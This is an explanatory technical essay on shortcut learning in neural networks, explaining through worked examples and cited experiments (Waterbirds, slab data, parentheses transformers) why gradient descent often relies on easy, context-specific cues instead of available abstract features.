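# Why gradient descent favors context-specific heuristics over available abstract representations

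## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph as input and returns a label such as "cow." Its developers collect labeled photographs and adjust the program until its labels match theirs, rather than writing down what a cow looks like. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can get nearly all of them right by responding to the grass, and nobody will notice until it is given a photograph of a cow somewhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from a commercial labeling service. The service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow at the shore included "water," "beach" and "seashore," and not "cow."

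Because a few photographs are only anecdotal evidence, Beery and colleagues ran a controlled test using camera traps, fixed cameras that animals trigger and whose background hardly changes from one picture to the next. They trained a classifier on pictures from some locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at new ones in the same region. It mislabeled 19 percent of the pictures from familiar locations and 41 percent of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8 and 20 percent, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The scenery around the animal therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Cameras and lighting also differed between locations.

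A context-specific heuristic is a rule that works only for inputs resembling part of the training data in form, topic or setting. For example, a network may seem to detect cows when it is actually detecting grass. The alternative is a rule built on an abstract representation, an internal encoding of a concept that stays the same across formats and settings. Researchers have found such representations in trained networks whose output still followed the narrow cue, so the lack of a better representation doesn't always explain why a network relies on a heuristic. In other cases training does arrive at the general rule, sometimes after a long delay. Why training leads to one or the other also matters in practice. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, through which developers try to make a model behave as they intend, "often generalizes poorly."

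Gradient descent, the standard training method, "favors" heuristics in the sense that, over many training runs, networks end up relying on the heuristic more often than on the general rule. The method is arithmetic and has no aims or preferences.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. A feature is a property of the input that the network can compute in this way and base its output on, such as a patch of green or the outline of a head with horns. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns internal representations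 into an output. In the simplest case, it is a single weighted sum.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on that example; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

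*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number η sets the size of each step, and the computer repeats the step many thousands of times. A weight moves only because moving it lowers the loss on the training examples. The formula has no term for cows or for photographs outside the training set.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

A simple network might have only two features. The first, *x*₁, is 1 when the photograph contains a cow shape and 0 otherwise, and the second, *x*₂, is the same for grass. The output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the target is 1 for photographs labeled "cow" and 0 for the rest. If cows and grass always occur together in training, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) is a cow detector and the pair (0, 1) is a grass detector, and both have zero loss. For a cow on a beach, the output is *w*₁, which the training data don't determine.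 In a network of any size, two rules that give identical outputs on every training example have identical loss, even if they differ on other inputs, so something other than the final loss must determine which one the network learns.

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent gives them equal updates until each reaches 0.5. If grass produces a stronger signal, so that *x*₂ is 3 when grass is present, each update to *w*₂ is three times as large as the update to *w*₁, and training with squared error as the loss ends at *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. The loss is still zero, but grass now supplies 0.9 of the output and the cow only 0.1. Adding a single training photograph of a cow without grass would in principle fix this, because only a weight of 1 on the cow and 0 on the grass would fit both kinds of photograph. This fix works because the model is so simple. Networks with nonlinear layers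 can rely on the stronger signal even when it is less reliable.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the example, cow shape and grass are equally predictive, but grass is more available. Cow shape is the core feature, the one that defines the task and stays valid when conditions change. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people define tasks and the data do not contain them, so which feature counts as core is a human decision. If a developer wanted to detect pasture instead of cows, grass would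 be the core feature.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three also fit new pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test could not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and shape. Such a change between a model's training data and the data it is later given is called a distribution shift. The shortcut depended on the network being fully connected, meaning that each pixel had its own weights. A convolutional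 network, which applies the same weights all over the image, could not have taken it.

The name "shortcut learning" comes from that article, though the phenomenon is older. Machine-learning researchers had discussed it as dataset bias or covariate shift, and psychologists who study animals called their version unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of rats that appeared to distinguish subtle colors on the walls of a maze, despite their poor color vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

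A broader term, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that was not used in training. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations; *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 is one example. Not every shortcut comes from underspecification. The paper also describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had put around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink could carry information that was missing from the rest of the image, so the most accurate rule for the training data had to use it. By contrast, if cows and grass always appear together in the training data, a classifier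 can be equally accurate using either one.

When training data fit more than one rule, arbitrary details of training can determine which one a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test sentences. The researchers also tested them on pairs where matching words gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor," although the words are the same. On pairs with this kind of swap, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, while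 guessing would give 50 percent.

Chance had a large effect, but the results still leaned toward failure. The worst copy failed every time, and the best one beat a coin toss by a modest margin. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found a consistent preference under cleaner conditions. In training sets built so that several visual cues predicted the label equally well, networks still relied on some cues more than others, color in particular. The paper's explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a rule based on a preferred cue than one based on a neglected cue, so training is more likely to end at a rule based on a preferred cue.

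Both luck and lean appear in an experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. One rule that fit the training strings was counting: there must be as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The other was nesting, which also requires that no parenthesis close before one has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither; a string like "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, and then they split:

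- Networks with one layer never learned nesting. A few of them, on unfamiliar strings, went by the first symbol alone. They cannot have been doing so on familiar strings, where that heuristic gets half of the negative examples wrong.
- Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the random seed and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights throughout training.
- Weight decay pushed two-layer networks toward nesting and three-layer networks toward counting, which is awkward for any claim that one of these rules is simply the simpler one.

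Four explanations for such outcomes recur across the cases: how fast the model learns each feature, how much total weight each rule requires, how much each rule lowers the loss on the training data, and what the model already contains.

### Three meanings of "available"

Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean how easily a feature can be extracted from the input. When people say a trained network has an abstract representation "available," they may mean any of three other things.

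They may mean that it is *readable*. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is readable at that layer.

They may mean that the representation is *in use elsewhere*, i.e. the model bases its output on it in some other task but not in this one.

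Or they may mean that it is *reachable by prompting*. The model does not compute the property from the input as it stands, but would if the input also contained different instructions or examples. Mucsányi and colleagues give an example. A language model that receives a few solved problems with only their answers often gets the next problem wrong, but with the same weights it can get that problem right if each solved problem comes with a worked explanation.

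In practice, a probe can detect a property that no output depends on, and it may miss something that a better prompt would bring out.

The distinction between readable and used features causes the most confusion, and the two-feature network illustrates it. Suppose the activations just before the readout are *x*₁ for cow shape and *x*₂ for grass, and the readout gives them weights of 0 and 1. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 will detect cow shape perfectly, but the network's output still depends only on grass. The researcher trained the probe's weights separately, and the network doesn't use them. A probe can even seem to find a concept that is absent. If all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, a "cow" probe may be detecting the grass.

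### Testing for use by intervention

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers keep the input fixed, change some of the internal activity while the network runs, and check whether the output changes. Setting a component's activity to zero or some neutral value is called ablation, and strengthening or weakening it is called steering. In the grass detector above, the output would change if the grass activation were set to zero, but not if the cow activation were.

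A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a case of this in a language model. When asked for the color of grass, the model answered "Green," and two internal features related to green were active in its middle layers. The two looked much alike by the usual descriptions, such as the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer to "Red." Inhibiting the other had no effect on the answer, although it was also active. But when the question was about the hex value of green, the six-character code for the color on a screen, steering against this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

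Interventions also have limits. If a second component can supply the same information, removing the first may change nothing even though the network normally relies on it. A component may also work against the rule it seems to implement. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that control which earlier symbols a transformer draws on. They found heads whose activity marked where a string broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule on unfamiliar strings. Yet ablation showed that some types of these heads suppressed the rule. Ablation's effect on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar ones, so an intervention on training-like inputs can be a poor guide to what the same component does after a distribution shift.

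## Artificial data: two usable features, one of them used

Researchers who construct their own data can choose how hard each feature is to detect and how accurate a classifier could be using that feature alone, whereas nobody can say exactly how accurate it could be using only a cow or only the grass around it, or how much harder the cow is to detect. They can also intervene on the input instead of on the network's activity. They replace one feature's value with its value from another example, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the output changes.

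### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built examples from 50 numbers each. One number was a linear feature, between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 were slab features. The values of a 5-slab feature fall into five separate ranges that alternate between the two classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts. Each of the 50 features is enough on its own to predict every label. They differ in simplicity, which here means the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from the feature. Simplicity can also mean a short description of the rule, as in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026).

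Networks of several designs learned to rank every positive test example above every negative one, and still did so after Shah and colleagues scrambled all 49 slab features. When the researchers scrambled only the linear feature, the ranking fell to chance. Scrambling the slabs barely changed the numerical outputs, so the slabs had little effect on the networks' confidence either. The result was the same with one linear feature and 249 slab features, in a network with 2,000 hidden units. When the researchers removed the linear feature from the training data, networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100 percent accuracy, so neither a shortage of data nor a lack of capacity had kept them from learning the slabs before.

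Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy using the digit alone, and swapping the photographs had no effect on them. This comparison is less clean than the one with slabs because the photographs were also slightly less informative than the digits. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy.

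Networks can ignore complex features even when using them would improve accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict only 95 percent of labels, while every 7-slab feature predicted all of them. The networks still used the linear feature and got 94 to 95 percent of test examples right. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98 percent or more, so they must have memorized many of the ones the linear feature mispredicted. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not change the result.

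Two other common remedies, averaging several independently trained networks and adversarial training, in which the training inputs include small alterations designed to cause mistakes, also failed. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, had more success on the stacked pictures with a modified form of gradient descent, run in successive rounds. Probes recovered the photograph's class substantially better from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round ones. The method therefore changed what the networks represented, whereas retraining only the last layer can use only the features a network already represents. In a test on shifted image data, however, combining networks trained this way did no better than combining ordinary ones.

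### Predictivity against availability

The slab experiments compare features that differ in shape. Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary a feature's availability while keeping its shape and predictivity fixed. They build each example from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Both numbers follow a bell curve centered above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones. The center's distance from zero sets the feature's predictivity, which is the share of examples in which the number's sign matches the label. They multiply each number by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction, and add the two resulting vectors to form a 100-number input. Amplification makes a feature larger in the input but adds no information about the label.

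Even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent, because both features are noisy and each adds information. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's. They call the difference the shortcut bias.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied too much on the amplified one. The bias persisted when the amplified feature was less predictive, for instance at 0.85 against 0.9 with 64 times the amplification, and enough amplification made the less predictive feature dominant. On that dataset, the bias grew with the number of layers. When the features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with nonlinear hidden layers were more biased than otherwise identical linear ones, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. In an image version, the color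 of a circle and the color of a square carried the two features. A standard image network relied too much on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the square was more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class center from zero. In a linear network, amplification has no effect on which feature the trained model relies on. In a network with the usual nonlinearity (negative numbers become zero), the direction of the bias depends on the sign of

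(*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

A positive sign means a bias toward the more available feature. If the features are equally predictive, μ₁ equals μ₂ and the sign is always positive. If the less available feature is predictive enough to have the larger product *a*μ, the bias favors that feature instead. The derivation assumes very little scatter within each class and approximates part of the formula, and the effect appears only in a ninth-order derivative. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

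### A two-feature model worked through

The result for linear networks applies to a model that has finished training. A small calculation shows that earlier in training, even a linear model can rely heavily on the more available feature.

The label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature is *x*₂ = *y*. The shortcut is *x*₁ = 3*s*, where *s* equals *y* in 90 percent of cases and −*y* in the rest. The model's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero. The loss is half the average squared difference between output and label. Only the weights (0, 1) give a loss of zero.

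Gradient descent needs only a few averages over the data. The average of *x*₁² is 9, that of *x*₂² is 1, and that of *x*₁*x*₂ is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. With small steps, the weights change at these speeds:

d*w*₁/d*t* = 2.4 − 9*w*₁ − 2.4*w*₂

d*w*₂/d*t* = 1 − 2.4*w*₁ − *w*₂

At the start the shortcut's weight grows 2.4 times as fast as the core weight. Since *x*₁ is also three times as large as *x*₂, the shortcut's contribution to the output grows 7.2 times as fast.

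The two equations are coupled, but they separate if one follows two particular combinations of the weights, called modes, instead of the weights themselves. The distance still to cover in each mode shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ*t*), where the rate λ solves λ² − 10λ + 3.24 = 0. The solutions are 9.665 and 0.335. The fast mode moves the weights in the direction (0.96, 0.27), which is mostly shortcut, and the slow mode in the direction (−0.27, 0.96), which removes the shortcut and adds the core feature. If the fast mode has finished and the slow one has hardly begun, the model stands at the middle row of this table:

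| Stage | Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Output where the cues agree | Output where they conflict | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the fast mode | (0.26, 0.07) | 0.84*y* | −0.70*y* | 0.31 |
| End | (0, 1) | *y* | *y* | 0 |

In the middle row, the model classifies 90 percent of the training examples correctly and gets every conflicting example wrong. If the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time, the model's accuracy would also drop to 10 percent. The model does eventually learn the correct solution, but about 29 times more slowly. The fast mode is 99 percent complete at *t* = 0.48, while the model starts classifying the conflicting examples correctly only at about *t* = 1.6. Larger steps would not close the gap, because above a step size of roughly 0.2 the fast mode overshoots further each time and training diverges.

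The correction takes longer when conflicts between the cues are rarer. If the cues agree in 99 percent of cases, the slow mode is nearly 280 times slower than the fast one. If they always agree, the slow mode's rate is zero and the correction never happens, as with the cow and the grass.

### Gradient starvation

The core weight changes slowly because the fast mode reduces the error that drives it. The push on the core weight (the average of *x*₂ times the remaining error) starts at 1. After the fast mode it is 0.31, although the core weight has covered only 7 percent of the distance to its final value. The agreeing examples make up nine tenths of the data but now supply less than half of the push, because the shortcut already accounts for most of their labels.

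*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect in 2018, in a case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a theory for cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss that most classifiers use. With two classes, each example contributes a gradient proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Once a shortcut has reduced that probability from its initial 0.5 to 0.01, the example's gradient is 50 times smaller for every weight, including those that could have learned the core feature.

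In their formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a network wide enough to behave as a linear function of its weights, when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples they affect. They also showed it in a small nonlinear network trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fit between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

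Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the network's output, which limits how confident the network can become. They tried it on colored digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the color matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on gray images. On blank colored images, the penalized network's answers followed the color as closely as the unpenalized network's did, but with less confidence, so when a digit was present its shape could outweigh the color.

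Even without starvation, ordinary training would have had a reason to use color in this test, because color predicted the training labels better than shape did. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 percent of them. The researchers used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, as was usual for this dataset.

Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature remains valid on new data, because a network that never learns the weaker features has fewer ways to overfit.

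### Shortcuts as leading patterns of the kernel

The two-mode calculation extends to networks with millions of weights through the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, the kernel is a number that indicates how far a small training step that raises the output for one of them also raises the output for the other. To compute it, one takes each weight in turn, multiplies the sensitivities of the two outputs to that weight, and adds up the products:

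*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w* · ∂*f*(*x*′)/∂*w*

For the linear model above, the kernel is *x*₁*x*₁′ + *x*₂*x*₂′. Its value is 10 for two positive examples with agreeing cues, both (3, 1), and −8 for a positive example with agreeing cues and one with conflicting cues, (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each step that improves the output for the common positive examples, whose cues agree, therefore worsens it for the rare ones, whose cues conflict.

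A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the dataset that the network learns independently, each at a rate given by its eigenvalue. In the worked example, the fast mode is the leading eigenfunction, with an eigenvalue of 9.665. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) showed more generally, in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, that for linear networks on clustered data, the shortcut corresponds to the largest eigenvalues if most examples lie in clusters defined by the shortcut and the cluster centers are about equally far from the origin. The network then learns the shortcut first.

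Lim and colleagues also found that the shortcut can keep an advantage after training has converged. In a simple case, 90 percent of the examples lie along a shortcut axis and 10 percent along a core axis, with all cluster centers at a distance of 1. If the examples scatter around their centers with a variance of 0.25, their formula gives final weights of 0.78 for the shortcut and 0.29 for the core feature. Without scatter, both weights would be 1. The worked example ended at exactly (0, 1) because its core feature had no scatter. With noise of variance 0.25 on *x*₂, it would end near (0.11, 0.59). These noisy cases end at the linear predictors with the lowest squared error, so this part of the shortcut's influence comes from the data and would remain under any method that minimized the same loss.

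Lim and colleagues also used the kernel to measure availability in real photographs, by checking how closely a set of labels lines up with the leading eigenfunctions. In a pretrained image network, labels based on a shortcut lined up better than the true labels. They had picked the shortcut labels by looking at the network's mistakes, so the network's agreement with those labels proves little, but the closer match to the kernel is a separate finding. In a cleaner test, they put a small patch in the corner of digit images as a shortcut, and its measured availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 to 7 pixels across.

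The analysis above treats the kernel as fixed, which is strictly true only for infinitely wide networks whose weights hardly move. Ordinary networks construct new features as they train, which changes the kernel. A linear model cannot use a slab feature, so the calculation does not account for how hard it is to build a nonlinear feature from scratch.

Leaving this out can reverse the prediction about longer training. In the worked example, training longer removes the bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied networks that start from very small weights, where the features do change. They proved that early in training the influential hidden units line up along a few directions, however many units the network has. For one family of datasets that no straight line can separate, they found that the network relies more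 heavily on a few features late in training. Experiments with stacked digits and photographs supported their suggestion that features from the middle of training may be more useful on new data than those from the end.

### Is max-margin bias the whole cause?

Another explanation concerns where training ends up rather than how fast it gets there. An example's margin is its label times the model's output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Under cross-entropy, a linear model that classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights. As the weights grow, their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

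Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that this solution favors shortcuts. Their data resemble the worked example, with a noiseless core feature and a shortcut that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. The shortcut is 10 times as large as the core feature, and each example also contains 298 numbers that are pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. When they reversed the shortcut's agreement with the label, the model's accuracy was below 40 percent, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

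When the two cues agree, a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, so the model can fit these examples with a smaller weight by using the shortcut. It can fit the examples where the cues conflict by memorizing their noise. In many dimensions, a weight vector built from the noise of a few examples greatly raises their margins and hardly changes those of the others. Puli and colleagues proved that when conflicts are rare enough, and both the shortcut's scale and the number of noise dimensions are large enough, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

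They argue that a bias toward simple features cannot explain this result, because both features are linear. They also argue that such a bias describes only the early part of training. As a remedy, they propose a loss that increases again once a margin passes a set threshold, which pushes all margins toward the same value. They prove that when there are more examples than input dimensions, a linear model with exactly equal margins on these data must use only the core feature.

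The remedy also worked on photographs. When the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the shortcut, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 73 percent to between 79 and 83 percent, depending on the version of the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported a much larger gain on the same dataset, from 40 to 83 percent, using one of those versions, spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate and weight decay alone could change the accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points, so much of the difference between the two gains may come from the baseline. They suggest that large values of both settings also stop margins from growing.

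Max-margin bias is therefore a real cause, but it can't be the only one. Squared error penalizes outputs above 1 just as it penalizes outputs below 1, so it doesn't favor larger margins. In the worked example, training with squared error eventually leads to the core feature, as Puli and colleagues would predict, but the shortcut dominates until the slow mode catches up. If training stops before then, the network can be biased toward the shortcut even without max-margin bias.

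Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, a linear network trained with cross-entropy approaches the decision boundary that squared error would give, including any reliance that boundary has on the shortcut. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result because they assumed a core feature without noise. When examples scatter around their cluster centers, a linear model generally cannot give them all the same margin.

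The slab experiments can fit the max-margin account, even though a boundary that used all the slabs would lie much farther from the data than the one the networks learned. Training maximizes the margin relative to the size of the weights, which need not mean a large distance in the input. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved under some technical conditions that for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, the max-margin solution uses only the linear feature, however many nonlinear features could also separate the classes. The network in their setting learns new features, so the max-margin account also applies beyond linear models.

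Some evidence suggests that gradients are not the cause of the preference for simple solutions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which training methods that do not use gradients also tended to find such solutions. The proposed reason is that more settings of the weights produce simple solutions, which is also how Scimeca and colleagues explained the preference for color.

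Changing the optimizer tests the role of learning speed more directly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that rescales each update so that all its independent directions have the same size. In linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. The paper also tests both methods on digit images with an added pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the strongest feature, and gradient descent relied on it for longer than Muon did and reached a higher accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. Learning the strongest feature first is thus a handicap only when that feature is the shortcut.

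## Bird photographs and language models: features present but not used

Shah and colleagues showed that networks did not use the slabs by scrambling them, but this did not show whether the networks had learned them. Later experiments with photographs distinguish between learning a feature and using it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

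Failures on so few images barely lower average accuracy. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent. When they replaced the test backgrounds with gray, it reached 93.7 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. They also trained a network on images in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent on images with gray backgrounds. These networks could recognize the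 birds, but the background often changed their answers.

However, the shortcut may not explain the whole loss in accuracy. The network trained on gray backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2 percent. Unfamiliar backgrounds alone apparently lowered its accuracy.

If a network already has features for the bird, a new last layer should be able to use them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the last layer and training only the new one, on a small held-out set with equally many images of each combination. They did the same for the blond-hair photographs described earlier and for two text tasks. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, before and after this retraining. It also includes group DRO, which trains the whole network to lower the loss of the worst group and requires a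 group label for every training example.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

With the new readout, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, with each combination of bird and background weighted by how common it was in training. Accuracy fell because the background helps identify the bird when the two usually match.

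On Waterbirds, group DRO's advantage over ordinary training came almost entirely from how the last layer weighted the features, not from better features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by retraining the last layer of networks trained each way. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent for ordinary training and 90.6 percent for group DRO. Afterward, it was 91.1 and 90.0 percent. The choice of network and its pretraining affected the features more than the choice between these two training methods. With a stronger pretrained network, ordinary training followed by a new last layer reached 97 percent.

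ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so the network may have had good bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds. The results show that this training left those features largely unused, but not that a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch would have learned them.

### Why the readout keeps the shortcut

A network that relies on the background gets the 240 exceptions wrong, and these account for most of its remaining loss. It can reduce that loss by giving more weight to the bird, or by memorizing details of each exception. If it memorizes them, too little error remains to shift the readout toward the bird, much as in gradient starvation.

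Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern when they trained only a linear classifier. They passed the Waterbirds images through a fixed, pretrained network, combined its outputs into a chosen number of random features, and fitted the classifier to those. With 90 random features, the classifier got 17.7 percent of the worst group wrong in training and 26.6 percent in testing. With enough features to fit every training image, its worst-group test error was at least 42.4 percent. On the hair photographs, where they trained whole networks, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 percent and the largest ones more than 60 percent. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

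These classifiers did badly even though Sagawa and colleagues had given every group the same total weight in the loss, so that one waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. The weights multiply the error on each example, so they have little effect once the model has memorized the examples and the error is close to zero. The max-margin solution described earlier does not depend on the weights, because its definition only requires a margin of at least 1 on every example. Discarding images from the larger groups worked better. A large model trained on the remaining images, less than 5 percent of the data, did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

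Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors the solution that requires less memorization, which would explain why a model relies on a shortcut and memorizes the exceptions instead of learning to recognize the bird. Their simulation has 3,000 examples, each with 100 numbers that carry the core feature and 100 that carry a shortcut. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90 percent of examples. The core numbers have a variance of 100 around their class averages, and the shortcut numbers have a variance of 1. The best rule based on the core numbers alone is right about 84 percent of the time, which leaves about 480 examples to memorize. The shortcut numbers identify the shortcut's value almost perfectly, so a rule based on them leaves only the 300 examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label.

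If the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, a model relying on it would have to memorize 1,500 examples. In that version of the simulation, the largest models did better on the worst group than any of the small ones. Counting examples is a simplification, since the theory concerns the size of the weights needed to fit them, but it correctly predicts which feature the large models use in both versions.

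Memorization probably also explains why Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by retraining the last layer on held-out images than by reusing training images. The network had already fitted the exceptions in the training set, so those exceptions were no longer evidence of which of its features would work on new images.

### When the core feature is missing

To test the limits of retraining the last layer, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each picture was a zero or a one, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half, which defined the label, was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck.

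When the top digit predicted every training label, the network misclassified every test picture in at least one group with mismatched halves, whether the bottom half showed digits, clothing or vehicles. A new readout still classified the digits and clothing accurately, but not the vehicles. When the top digit predicted only 99 percent of the labels, a new readout classified the vehicles almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut. Exceptions in 1 percent of the training pictures were therefore enough for the network to learn features for the vehicles, but not to rely on them fully.

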